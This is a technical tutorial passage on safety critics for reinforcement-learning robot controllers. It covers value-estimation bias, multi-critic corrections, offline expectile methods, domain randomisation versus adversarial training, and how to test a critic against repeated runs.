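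Near the edge of the safe set, the present margin is often well above zero, and the sign of the value depends on future margins. The cap therefore protects least against overestimation where a filter most needs an accurate value. It does guarantee that a state already in failure never gets a positive target.

### How noise and bootstrapping enlarge the error

With deterministic dynamics, the estimates in a value table can converge exactly, but random transitions keep them fluctuating. If Q-learning moves an estimate a fixed fraction η of the way towards each target, and the targets vary independently with standard deviation σ, the estimate's long-run standard deviation is σ√(η/(2−η)).

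The robot's brakes slip one time in ten on the wet floor, so the two targets of 1.39 and −1.05 have a standard deviation of 0.73 metres. With a step size of η = 0.1, the estimate fluctuates by about 0.17 metres, and with η = 0.01 by about 0.05. Shrinking the step size over time removes the fluctuation when the values are stored in a table, but a neural network keeps some error however long it trains.

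Bootstrapping, which means training an estimate on other estimates, then carries the error back to earlier states. Suppose a robot is certain to end up 0.5 metres inside a wall, whichever of ten actions it takes in each earlier state. If every state adds an average error of 0.154, the highest estimate is −0.35 one step before the crash, −0.19 two steps before, −0.04 three steps before and +0.12 four steps before. The value can keep rising in earlier states until it reaches the present margin. Training the policy on these values makes the problem worse, because the policy learns to head for the states with the largest errors.

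### What researchers have measured

The clearest measurements of this optimism come from reward critics. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained standard deep Q-learning on Atari games and compared its value estimates with the rewards its best policies earned. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes enormously, even though the games were deterministic. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell when the overestimates began.

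Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, added noise to the rewards in a small grid world. The best policy's true value was about 0.36, and Q-learning overestimated it by 14.4. A small constant step size of 0.05 cut the error to 0.1, as the fluctuation formula would suggest. Lowering the discount factor γ also helped. On a pole-balancing task with a neural network, reducing γ from 0.999 to 0.97 cut the error from 1,459 to 3.5. Lowering γ is a poor remedy for a safety critic, though, because it adds another source of optimism.

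A cost critic estimates the total discounted cost of unsafe steps, so it is dangerous when its estimates are too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias by comparing the critics of two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the environments tested. Gao and colleagues argue that a policy trained to reduce its estimated cost moves towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as choosing the action with the highest estimated reward favours actions whose reward is overestimated.

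This is good evidence that cost critics can underestimate costs during training, but it doesn't isolate the cause. A critic that lags behind a policy whose costs are rising would also underestimate them. And the result concerns summed costs, so it doesn't show how large the error is in a critic of the minimum margin, which has the cap.

The top-scored action gave disappointing results on the robot arm that poured almonds. This fits the same pattern, though the researchers did not measure the critic's errors.

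### Two critics or more

Double Q-learning uses one critic to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. With critics Q₁ and Q₂, the safety target becomes

y = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), Q₂(s', a*) }, where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s',a').

If the two critics' errors are independent, the error that led Q₁ to pick an action doesn't raise Q₂'s estimate of that action. When all ten actions have a true value of −0.1, Q₂'s estimate of the chosen action averages −0.1, which is correct. But when some actions are better than others, Q₁ sometimes picks a worse one, so Q₂'s estimate averages less than the true maximum.

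Another method, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of two estimates for the same action. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) extends it to N critics by taking each action's lowest estimate and then the highest of these across the actions. The table gives the average result for the ten-action state and for a second state where one action is safe, with a value of +0.05, and the other nine have a value of −0.1. The critics' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the table leaves out the cap and the discount.

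| Method | All ten actions at −0.1 | One action at +0.05, nine at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| One critic | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Double Q-learning | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Lower of two critics | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lowest of four critics | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The lower of two critics' values has the correct sign in both states here, although it still overestimates the unsafe state's value by 0.07. Using the lowest of four removes the bias in the unsafe state but makes the safe state look unsafe, and using the lowest of eight would lower the safe state's value to about −0.09. Lan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the bias with N critics when all M actions have the same true value and the errors are spread uniformly between −b and b. The bias is γb(1 − 2t), where t is the product of i/(i + 1/N) for i from 1 to M. With ten actions, t is 0.27 for two critics and 0.50 for four,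 so four critics nearly remove the bias under these assumptions too. As the number of critics grows, the bias approaches −γb.

The right number of critics varies by state, because the bias depends on how many actions have similar values. The calculation also assumes that the critics make independent errors, but two networks trained on the same transitions often make similar ones. If their errors were identical, a second critic would change nothing. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that when a policy network chooses the actions in double Q-learning, the policy changes slowly, so the current critic and its older copy stay similar and the bias remains.

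Pessimism also spreads through bootstrapping, and the cap doesn't stop downward errors. A filter that relies on a pessimistic critic intervenes too often, and it may block the actions that would show the critic that a narrow passage is safe. Lan and colleagues showed a similar effect in a small decision problem with random rewards. Double Q-learning learned to avoid the noisy option even when it was worth taking, but found the best policy faster than ordinary Q-learning when it wasn't. These were reward critics, but the same trade-off applies to safety critics. Optimism encourages exploration, and exploring the edge of the safe set is much riskier on a real machine than in a simulator.

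Another correction uses the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. For a margin critic, it subtracts k standard deviations across the networks from their mean. For costs, *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds k standard deviations to the mean, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from. The correction is small wherever the networks agree, so it can't correct an error they all share.

Gao and colleagues instead store recently visited unsafe states and add an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in sampled runs and falls when they are above. They report far fewer constraint violations with rewards comparable to those of other methods. The program can add the extra cost only after it has visited similar unsafe states, and while the extra cost applies, the critic no longer estimates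 the task's cost alone.

In *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a distributional critic to reduce overestimation, but only for the reward. They argue that it doesn't suit the cost because the limit on cost is a constant. That reason is weak when the dynamics are random, because the accumulated cost varies between runs even if the limit doesn't. Since they apply the distributional critic only to the reward, their results don't show whether it would correct a safety critic.

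### When a lower value means safer

Taking the lower of two critics' values is cautious only if higher values mean safer, as they do for a safety margin or a survival probability. If the critics estimate cost or failure probability, the policy picks the action with the lowest value. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, so the cautious choice is the higher of the two critics' values.

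Most published code for reward critics uses the lower of two critics' estimates, so an engineer who copies it into a failure critic makes the optimism worse. Suppose ten actions each have a true failure probability of 10%, the estimates have errors of three percentage points, and the limit is 5%. With one critic, the lowest estimate averages 5.4%. Taking the lower of two estimates for each action lowers the average to 4.4%, so the state appears to meet the limit. Taking the higher of the two raises it to 8.0%.

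Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) handle this optimism correctly in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Their method, FISOR, takes the lower value from two reward critics and the higher value from two safety critics, where a positive safety value means a violation.

Reversing the sign of the margin requires four changes to the program. The maximum over actions becomes a minimum, the minimum with the present margin becomes a maximum, the lower of two critics becomes the higher, and any regression towards good outcomes must aim at the low end of the values instead of the high end. The third change can be tested by checking that, wherever the two critics disagree, the combined output is the value that indicates more danger.

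### Credit for lucky outcomes

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, so they can't try out an action to correct an error. A maximum over all actions includes some that never appear in the data, for which the critic's values are little more than guesses. Zheng and colleagues use the equivalent minimum over actions and warn that it can badly underestimate violations for this reason. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls the same problem an optimistic bias.

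A common solution is to replace the maximum with an expectile of the recorded values. The τ-expectile of a random number is the point m at which τ times the average excess above m equals (1−τ) times the average shortfall below it. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest possible value. A program can learn it by minimizing squared errors, weighted by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1−τ when it is below.

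A critic that regresses towards an upper expectile of sampled targets can overvalue an action, because a high target may come from good luck rather than a good action. Suppose an action leads to a margin of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the present margin is at least 1, and there is no discount. The average is 0, and half the runs fail. The expectile m satisfies τ(1−m) = (1−τ)(1+m), so m = 2τ−1. At τ = 0.9, the critic gives the action a value of 0.8 and would rank it above an action that always leaves a margin of 0.5.

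*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) identified this flaw and avoided it by using two networks. One learns Q(s,a) by ordinary squared error, which averages over the random next states. The other learns V(s) as an upper expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions. In the example, Q is 0, and V is also 0 if this is the only recorded action.

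FISOR follows this design with the signs reversed. Its Q averages over transitions, and only the expectile over actions favours low violations, so it is not directly exposed to the lucky-outcome bias. When the dynamics are random, it still has the gap that remains with exact estimates. Its protection against the bias depends on the network averaging over similar transitions. If the data contain ten nearly identical actions from similar states and a flexible network memorises each sampled outcome, the expectile over actions will again favour the actions with lucky outcomes.

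Zheng and colleagues define the value as the worst violation along a trajectory, without averaging over random trajectories, and the caveat in their conclusion is about limited data. Their benchmark doesn't provide a margin, so they set it to −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones. They chose these numbers because the method worked best when the predicted values averaged around zero. When outcomes are random, that choice also sets a tolerance for risk. If a single random step decides the outcome, the average value is negative, and so counts as safe, whenever the chance of failure is below 1/26, or about 3.8%.

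The FISOR policy stayed within the cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. The method aims for no violations, but the limits allowed 10 units of cost per episode on the harder tasks and 5 on the others, and the policy used 89% of its limit on one car-pushing task. The result doesn't show whether the critic, the policy or the data caused these violations. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which builds on the same theory, states its recursion for deterministic dynamics and notes that the learned version is not in itself a safety guarantee.

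Other offline methods are more likely to mistake luck for a good action. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the discounted safety equation, but its network scores states, not actions. Without a separate Q to average over next states, an expectile of the recorded targets can't distinguish a good action from a lucky transition. *V-OCBF* derives its method for systems in which the state and control determine the next state, so every good outcome comes from the action. On a wet floor, the same training would credit the robot's braking for stops that happened only because the brakes happened to grip.

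Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a set of safe states instead of a margin. They begin with every state that isn't in failure and shrink the set step by step. A recorded transition counts as a success if it involves no violation and ends inside the previous set. For a state with success rate p, the weighted training gives an output of

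τp / (τp + (1−τ)(1−p)).

At τ = 0.9, a success rate of 10% produces an output of 0.5, and as τ approaches 1, any success rate above zero produces an output near 1. Wang and Zhang correct for this weighting afterwards and keep a state only if its estimated success rate reaches a chosen minimum. But this rate is an average over both the recorded actions and the random transitions. A rate of 10% could mean that one action in ten always works, so the state is safe, or that every action works one time in ten, so the robot will probably fail whichever action it takes.

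Their program also keeps a state in the safe set if a recorded run from it stayed safe for long enough, whatever the network's estimate. When the dynamics are deterministic, such a run proves that the state can stay safe for that many steps, but one lucky run is enough to keep a dangerous state in the set when they are random. Wang and Zhang say their proof of recovering the safe set assumes deterministic transitions, and they checked the sets on the Dubins car, a standard model without noise.

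The method's final stage scores each action with two networks and takes the lower score, which is the cautious choice because the scores estimate the probability of success. These networks use ordinary training, so they average over random transitions. But their training labels come from the set of states that the earlier stage kept, so an action that reliably leads to a state kept because of one lucky run can still receive a high score.

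## Training over randomised simulator settings

Simulators are another source of overoptimistic values. Domain randomisation means training over many randomly drawn simulator settings. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulator that can randomise friction, mass and gravity, among other things, and can change most physics settings while it runs. Engineers seldom know a real robot's exact friction, which also changes from floor to floor, so a policy that works across a range of frictions is more likely to work on the real floor.

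People often call such a policy, or a critic trained alongside it, robust. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) presents domain randomisation as a way to improve robustness, and *Isaac Lab* claims that it makes policies invariant to the settings. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes it more carefully, both as a way to keep the learner from fitting the quirks of a single simulator and as a way to represent uncertainty about the real machine through the spread of settings. Neither description is about the worst case, and *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that the objective is typically the average return over the settings.

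### What the average hides

Suppose the simulator picks one of 100 equally likely frictions at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. On 99 of them, the robot never falls, and its minimum margin is +1. On the other, it always falls, and its minimum margin is −1. The critic's input includes the robot's position and speed but not the friction, so its output is the same for all 100. Training on squared error moves that output to the mean, (99 × 1 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The worst-case value is −1, and the mean would reach zero only if the robot fell on 50 of the frictions.

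The survival probability here is 99%. If a company ships 100 robots to 100 such floors, 99 of them never fall and one falls every time, rather than each robot falling once in a hundred runs.

A critic trained on complete runs learns a weighted average. If ξ stands for the setting,

V(s) = sum over ξ of w(ξ|s) × (average minimum margin from s under ξ),

where w(ξ|s) is the share of the training data at state s that comes from setting ξ. This share can differ from the probability with which the simulator draws the setting, because a setting that ends episodes early produces less data. Suppose the 99 safe episodes last 1,000 steps each and the one on ice ends after 10. Ice then supplies about one transition in 9,900 instead of one in 100. If the robot's state looks the same at every step of a steady walk, the critic's value is 0.9998.

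### A constant setting mistaken for noise

Critics that learn from single transitions can make a second error. The setting stays the same for a whole episode, but a stored transition usually contains only the state, the action, the margin and the next state. When training pools transitions from all settings, the update cannot use the fact that successive steps shared a setting, so the critic can learn the value of a system that gets a new setting at every step.

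A drone that can't resist the wind is ten steps from a wall. In half of the episodes the wind pushes it one step towards the wall every second, and in the other half one step away, so it hits the wall within ten seconds with probability 0.5. If the wind took a new random direction every second, the drone would need ten pushes in a row towards the wall, which has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The earlier example of five learned networks had the same problem, because choosing a new network at every imagined step made three slips in a row look rare.

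The probability the critic learns depends on where the training episodes start. If every episode starts ten steps from the wall, only drones with the harmful wind reach nine steps. All the data at nine steps come from that wind, so the critic correctly learns that a crash is certain. At ten steps, it averages a certain crash with a certain escape and gets 0.5.

Engineers often start episodes in many states so that the critic learns about all of them. The data at each distance then include both winds. If a share w of the transitions at every distance comes from the harmful wind, the learned chance of a crash within ten steps is w¹⁰.

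| Training data | Learned chance of a crash within ten steps |
|---|---|
| All episodes start ten steps away | 0.50 |
| Starts at every distance, half the data from the harmful wind | 0.001 |
| Starts at every distance, 90% from the harmful wind | 0.35 |
| Starts at every distance, 95% from the harmful wind | 0.60 |

The true chance is 0.5 in every row, because the simulator still picks each wind half the time. The last two rows could come from sampling dangerous transitions more often from the replay buffer, the store of past transitions. This can push the estimate above or below the true chance.

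The error can also make a safe machine look dangerous. With a wind that changes at random, the drone wanders back and forth. Its chance of having hit the wall passes 50% after about 220 steps, reaches about 75% after 1,000, and approaches 100% as the steps continue. With a constant wind, the chance never rises above 50%.

Pooling also gives the wrong risk if a single step on ice is enough to make the robot fall. The robot's true chance of falling is 1% over any number of steps. But if 1% of the data at every state comes from ice, the pooled critic learns a 1% risk at each step, which compounds to 63% over 100 steps. So pooling makes the critic underestimate the risk of failures that need many steps in a row in the same setting, and overestimate the risk of failures that a single step in a bad setting can cause.

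As shown earlier, the learned value V is never below the expected minimum margin μ if the next state depends only on the current state, the action and fresh noise. With a hidden setting, this still holds for an imaginary machine that gets a new setting at every step, but for the real machine V can be too high or too low.

Longer targets reduce this error because each recorded stretch of a run uses a single simulator setting. In the drone example, a ten-step target gives 0.5 wherever the episodes start.

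### Giving the critic the setting

The simulator sets the friction, so the program can give it to the critic as an input. The critic then learns V(s,ξ), and each target uses the value of the next state under the same ξ. For the drone, the critic learns that a crash is certain with one wind and impossible with the other. An engineer can average the two values or take the lower one.

An extra input of this kind can also make training more stable. In *Learning to Manipulate Object Collections Using Grounded State Representations* (2019), a robot learned to push small objects using camera images. Randomising the simulator made the estimates from the images noisy even when the underlying state was unchanged. The policy achieved high success rates when the critic used the simulator's state instead, and failed to learn without this change. This result concerns task learning and doesn't show that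 a safety value would be accurate.

One difficulty is that a safety filter on the real robot can't observe ξ. Another appears when the critic also chooses actions. Suppose one of two lanes is icy, ξ determines which one, and the robot can't tell them apart. A critic that is given ξ can always pick the dry lane, so its value is +1 in both settings, and the minimum over settings is also +1. But a real robot that always takes the same lane, whichever it is, crashes in one of the two settings.

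To avoid this, the program should train V(s,ξ) for a policy that uses only what the robot can sense. When it compares actions, it should first find each action's lowest value over the settings, then choose the action whose lowest value is highest. In this example, both lanes then score −1.

### Estimating the setting from recent motion

A robot can sometimes work out its setting from how it has been moving. The drone, for example, can tell the wind direction from a single push. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of decision problems with unknown parameters, such as friction. They prove that, under mild conditions, a policy trained this way can work in the real world without any real training data, and they stress the value of policies with memory. A critic can use memory too, by taking recent states and actions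 as extra inputs.

However, the robot may get no clear sign of a dangerous setting until it fails. A robot that stands still learns nothing about the floor's friction. Suppose one floor in 100 is ice, as before, and that a small slip is 50 times as likely on ice as on other floors. After one slip, the chance that the robot is on ice rises from 1% to 34%. The average margin falls to 0.33, so a filter with its threshold at zero still lets the robot continue.

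### Taking the worst settings

If the critic knows the setting, the engineer can replace the average over settings with the minimum or with CVaR. In the 100-friction example, the worst 5% are ice and four safe frictions, so CVaR at 5% is (−1 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.6. CVaR at 1% is −1, the same as the minimum.

Like the CVaR critic whose data contained no crashes, these values can miss a rare dangerous setting if the program samples only some of the settings. If 1% of the range is dangerous, it takes about 300 random draws to have a 95% chance of hitting that part. The values also depend on how the critic treats the remaining noise. If the setting fixes the friction but gusts vary at random, the minimum over settings is the worst average over gusts, not the value under the worst gusts.

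An opponent that chooses the simulator setting can search for bad ones instead of relying on random sampling to find them. It can choose once per episode or at every step. Choosing at every step gives it more ways to cause a failure, so the value is never higher than when it chooses once. This can be needlessly cautious for a setting like a robot's mass, which doesn't change between steps. The standard robust update uses an opponent that chooses at every step, and has the advantage that the critic doesn't need the setting as an input. For an opponent that chooses once, the setting has to be part of the state.

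### Conditioning on a disturbance bound

A critic can take a limit on the disturbance as an input instead of the setting itself. Its value is then V(s,b), where b is, for example, the strongest wind the drone should expect. The filter measures the wind and uses the value for the matching b. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) explains the main weakness of this approach, which is that each value assumes its limit will hold for the rest of the flight. The value for a drone in a calm courtyard therefore doesn't account for a windy alley ahead. Using the strongest wind found anywhere avoids this, but may make the drone far too cautious everywhere else.

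Tonkens and colleagues instead condition the value on how fast the limit can grow. If the wind changes by at most 0.2 m/s per metre and the drone flies at no more than 5 m/s, the wind it meets can change by at most 1 m/s every second. Their critic assumes that the limit keeps growing at such a rate until it reaches the strongest wind in the area. They train values for a range of rates in advance, and during flight the filter estimates the wind and its rate of change to find the right value.

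The method needs a refuge, such as a docking place, where the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind. It also suits disturbances that change smoothly, so a sudden gust from behind a building could break its assumptions. Tonkens and colleagues report that the method made a quadcopter substantially safer than existing approaches did, in simulation and on hardware, without much loss of performance.

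### Using a critic to choose the training conditions

A program can also change how often each setting appears. If it drew ice 20 times in 100 instead of once, the average in the friction example would fall from 0.98 to 0.6. The lower value equals CVaR at 5% under the original probabilities.

Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, use a safety critic to change the training conditions in this way for a four-legged robot. Their critic learns the whole distribution of a discounted sum of safety costs, so higher values mean more danger. The costs cover excessive tilting, legs folding too close to the body, and contacts with the thigh or shank. The critic receives exact simulator data, and its output sets the priorities for training:

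1. For each state in an episode, the program averages the two highest of the critic's 32 quantiles, which is roughly the worst 5% of outcomes.
2. It averages these numbers over the episode to get a score for that episode.
3. It samples terrain levels and speed commands with high scores more often, but keeps 30% of the sampling uniform.
4. It also stores random events, such as pushes or changes in friction, and replays those from high-scoring episodes more often.

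The policy's reward and its training algorithm do not change. The policy still maximises an average, but dangerous conditions count for more in it.

The experiments compared this method with three others on a simulated ANYmal-D robot, using six training seeds for each. The strongest competitor favoured conditions in which the robot's rewards were rising fastest. In tests weighted towards difficult terrain, the robot's failure rate was 6.2% with that competitor and 4.8% with the safety critic. With even more weight on difficult terrain, the rates were 7.2% and 6.7%.

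Replacing the worst-outcome score with the critic's mean lowered the average success rate from 93.1% to 90.4%. The worst-outcome score did better on five of the six seeds. But the 2.7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2, and Ovinnikov and colleagues warn that results vary too much between seeds to attribute the difference to the choice of score alone.

The 10% of states that the critic scored highest had 6.9 times the average rate of body collisions within the next two seconds. This shows that the critic ranks states usefully, but not that its values are correct. Because the program changes how often each condition appears, the critic's averages no longer describe the original mix of conditions. This does no harm here, because the robot doesn't use the critic after training.

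The hardware results are the strongest part of the study. In one test, robots crossed a 25 cm step 100 times for each of three seeds.

| Training method | Crossings with a shank collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Fastest-improving conditions | 29.0 | 14.3 |
| Safety critic | 10.7 | 29.0 |

In a second test, on stairs, a robot with standard training hit its shanks in 33 of 50 trials, and one trained with the safety critic did so in none. The first test showed a weakness, because foot scuffs, which the safety cost did not count, were twice as common with the safety critic as with the strongest competitor in simulation.

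### Safety values for a humanoid

*λ-Reachability* trains a critic that is more like the ones in the earlier sections, since the critic predicts the worst future margin of a fixed policy. Each episode begins with a random event that pushes a simulated humanoid towards danger. The table shows how often two critics classified a state as safe when it led to failure. One was trained with the discounted one-step update, and the other with targets that cover about 100 steps on average.

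| Test | One-step critic | Long-target critic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, avoiding a ball | 60% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, avoiding a ball | 72% | 31% |

*λ-Reachability* attributes the one-step critic's errors to the slow spread of information about distant failures. Long targets would also help with hidden settings, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. Even the better critic missed far more failures on the real robot than in simulation, so training on random events did not make its values reliable outside the simulator.

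### Random against adversarial training

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Gameplay Filters*. They trained safety policies for a four-legged robot to withstand forces of up to 50 newtons on its body. One policy trained with randomised conditions, and another trained against an opponent that learned to cause failures. They then pulled the real robot from several directions and recorded the largest force each policy withstood, in newtons. The last column is for a walking policy without safety training.

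| Direction of pull | Adversarial training | Randomised training | Walking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, low | 101 | 46 | 83 |
| Left, high | 150 | 43 | 97 |
| Right, low | 122 | 57 | 83 |
| Right, high | 122 | 72 | 59 |

The randomised policy fell short of the 50-newton limit when pulled from the left, and the ordinary walking policy did better than it in three of the four directions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a random policy becomes exponentially less likely to produce the worst disturbance as the number of disturbance inputs grows.

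The size of the gap supports the researchers' conclusion, but they warn that they could not reproduce identical conditions for each policy, so the hardware results do not allow a precise comparison.

In simulation, random disturbances were also less demanding than an opponent trained specifically to defeat the adversarially trained policy. The policy stayed safe in 88% of 1,000 games with random disturbances, but in only 37% against that opponent.

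### Why engineers still average

Domain randomisation needs only a range for each simulator setting, not an opponent or a model of the worst disturbance. Adversarial training is harder to keep stable. *MAGICS* warns that training the controller and its opponent naively can cause severe oscillation. Its correction made each update of one algorithm take about 10.5 times as much computation, or 1.8 times with an approximation.

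Policies trained with randomisation often work on real machines. Even the robot with standard training in the stair test completed 49 of its 50 trials. If a company operates many robots on many floors, and each fall costs about the same, the average over settings determines its total repair bill.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* accepts averaging over simulator settings when users know, or can check, that average training performance carries over to the real environment. It considers averaging unacceptable when safety or regulation requires good performance in rare settings that nobody can test well enough.

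Chen and Hu's proof does not remove this concern, because its bound on the loss in performance grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). Even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, the policy with the best average reward can break the real cost limit, as an example in *SPiDR* (2025) shows. A tiny error at each step can matter because the total cost in that example multiplies it by γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

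Choosing better settings can help. One method fits their distribution to data recorded from the real system, so that the simulator concentrates on plausible settings. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) instead starts with a narrow range and widens it when its critics' estimates differ too much on data from the target environment. For a legged robot, it starts with friction from 1.5 to 2.0 and added mass from −1 to 1 kg, and widens one range at a time.

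A wider range of frictions gives the policy more experience, but it can also raise the average value without making the robot safer. If the engineer adds 100 more frictions on which the robot never falls, the critic's value rises from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the robot still falls every time it walks on ice.

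## Testing a critic and wording the safety claim

A critic outputs one number, which could be an average over frictions, a probability or a worst case. An engineer can find out which by recording how the critic was trained, running the policy many times from the same states, and comparing the results with the critic's output. The safety claim should contain only what the record and the runs support.

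### Recording the training conditions

A useful record has six entries.

- *Operator.* This is the equation that the training code applies, including where it takes the average. The engineer should copy it from the line that computes the target, because the equation in the accompanying paper may differ.
- *Source of noise.* Randomness can come from the simulator, from physical variation in recorded data, from other people's behaviour or from the policy itself.
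- *Disturbance set.* The entry gives a limit for each disturbance and says how training picked values within it, whether by random draws, through a trained opponent or from whatever the weather did that day.
- *Horizon.* This is the number of steps, and of seconds, for which the claim has to hold.
- *Discount.* The engineer should note γ together with the length of a time step, because the same γ covers fewer seconds when steps are shorter.
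- *Policy.* This is the controller whose future the critic predicts, which is often not the controller that the robot will use.

The critic in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* shows how far the theory and the training can differ. It scores how well a car can swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road without colliding or skidding out of control.

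| Entry | Theory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Worst case over disturbances | Squared error on one recorded next state at a time, which averages over disturbances |
| Source of noise | An opponent | Variation in more than 300 manoeuvres by five professional drivers |
| Disturbance set | Model error and road excitation, with no size in the definition | Whatever happened during those manoeuvres |
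| Horizon | Long enough to complete the manoeuvre | A random stop, through the discount |
| Discount | Approaching 1 | 0.99 |
| Policy | The best possible response | Roughly the better of the drivers' recorded actions |

The car in the experiments follows another policy, trained in simulation in a second stage that used the critic as a cost. Along the car's path, the critic's value estimates how well the better drivers would have coped from each state, not what the car's own policy will do next.

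The record also shows how much evidence a large dataset contains. The researchers trained on about 4.4 million transitions, many of them made by mirroring and shifting the original manoeuvres. If a disturbance occurs once in 1,000 manoeuvres, there is a 74% chance that 300 manoeuvres won't include it, and mirroring or shifting them doesn't change that chance.

### Comparing the output with repeated runs

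With the record complete, the engineer can test the critic.

1. Choose start states that the training did not use, with extra ones near the safety filter's threshold, where a wrong sign matters most.
2. Run the recorded policy from each start many times, with fresh noise each time, for the whole horizon.
3. Note the lowest margin of each run and whether the run failed.
4. For each start, calculate the mean lowest margin, the share of runs that survived (with a confidence interval) and a low quantile of the margins, such as the 5% quantile.
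5. Check which of these figures the critic's output follows from one start to the next.

Suppose an engineer tests a critic with γ very close to 1 on four starting states. The table gives the figures that the test results would converge to over a very large number of runs. Margins are in metres.

| Start | Mean lowest margin | Survival frequency | 5% quantile | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
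| Pillar, then open floor, then wet patch | −0.28 | 60% | −1 | 0.20 |
| Open floor, then wet patch | 0.20 | 60% | −1 | 0.20 |
| 5 cm of clearance, but a 10-metre crash 1% of the time | −0.05 | 99% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Stopped 1 metre from the wall | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The critic's output equals the mean lowest margin at every start except the pillar, where it is 0.48 too high. The sampled update produces this pattern when uncertainty lies more than one step ahead. The output can't be a survival probability, because it is negative at a start where 99% of runs survive. It can't be the 5% quantile either, because on the open floor it is 0.20 and the quantile is −1.

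Dangerous states tend to have lower average margins, survival frequencies and quantiles, so a critic that estimates one of these will usually correlate with the others. Correlation therefore isn't enough to identify which one the critic estimates. If the critic is meant to output a survival probability, the engineer can group the starting states by output and count how many runs survive in each group. Of the runs from states with outputs between 0.90 and 0.95, between 90% and 95% should survive.

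Some estimates need many more runs than others to become precise. After 1,000 runs from the pillar, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±0.04 metres. At the start with the rare 10-metre crash, the measured mean is −0.05 metres and the interval is about ±0.06 metres, which is too wide to show whether the true mean is negative. The survival frequency there is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 98.2% to 99.5%.

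If γ is well below 1, the engineer should compare the output with a discounted score for each run instead of the plain lowest margin. Let z_t be the lowest margin up to step t. The score of a run with T steps is

(1−γ)z_0 + (1−γ)γz_1 + … + (1−γ)γ^(T−1) z_(T−1) + γ^T z_T.

This averages over every possible random stop, so one run covers them all. The last term assumes that the margin never falls below z_T later, so the runs have to be long. At γ = 0.99, that term still has 37% of the weight after 100 steps and falls to 1% only after about 460.

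When the output matches none of the figures, the cause may be the operator or a badly fitted network. To tell which, the engineer samples many next states from a start state, computes the training target for each using the critic's own values, and averages the targets. At the pillar, every next state is the open floor, where the critic outputs 0.20, so the average target is min{0.2, 0.2} = 0.20. The critic also outputs 0.20 at the pillar, so the network fits its target there and the whole error of 0.48 comes from the operator.

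The critic's value can be far off even when the one-step check shows only a small difference, because errors add up over steps. If the difference is at most ε in every state, the value can be wrong by up to ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a difference of 1 centimetre allows an error of up to 1 metre.

The worst-case reading is the easiest one to refute. If γ is close to 1 and every disturbance stays within the stated limits, a single run whose lowest margin falls below the critic's value refutes it. Surviving random noise does little to confirm the reading, so the engineer has to train a new opponent against the finished controller. The quadruped policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained against an opponent failed far more often against a new opponent than against random disturbances.

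A safety filter needs its own test runs because the critic's output usually applies to the case where the fallback policy acts from the start, but in use the task policy acts until the filter intervenes. Runs that support a claim about the whole system therefore have to include the task policy, the filter and the fallback policy, with the threshold fixed in advance. An engineer who adjusts the threshold until the test runs succeed needs new runs to measure the result.

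### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the engineer wants to show that a controller fails in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true failure probability were 1%, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be 0.99^n, which is 5.004% for 298 runs and 4.95% for 299. So 299 independent runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1%, because a controller that failed 1% of the time or more would complete all 299 without a failure less than 5% of the time.

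From the same 299 runs, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all runs keep a margin no lower than the lowest one observed. This requires no assumption about the shape of the margin's distribution. If the lowest margin was 0.12 metres, the engineer can claim, with the same confidence, at least 0.12 metres of clearance in at least 99% of runs.

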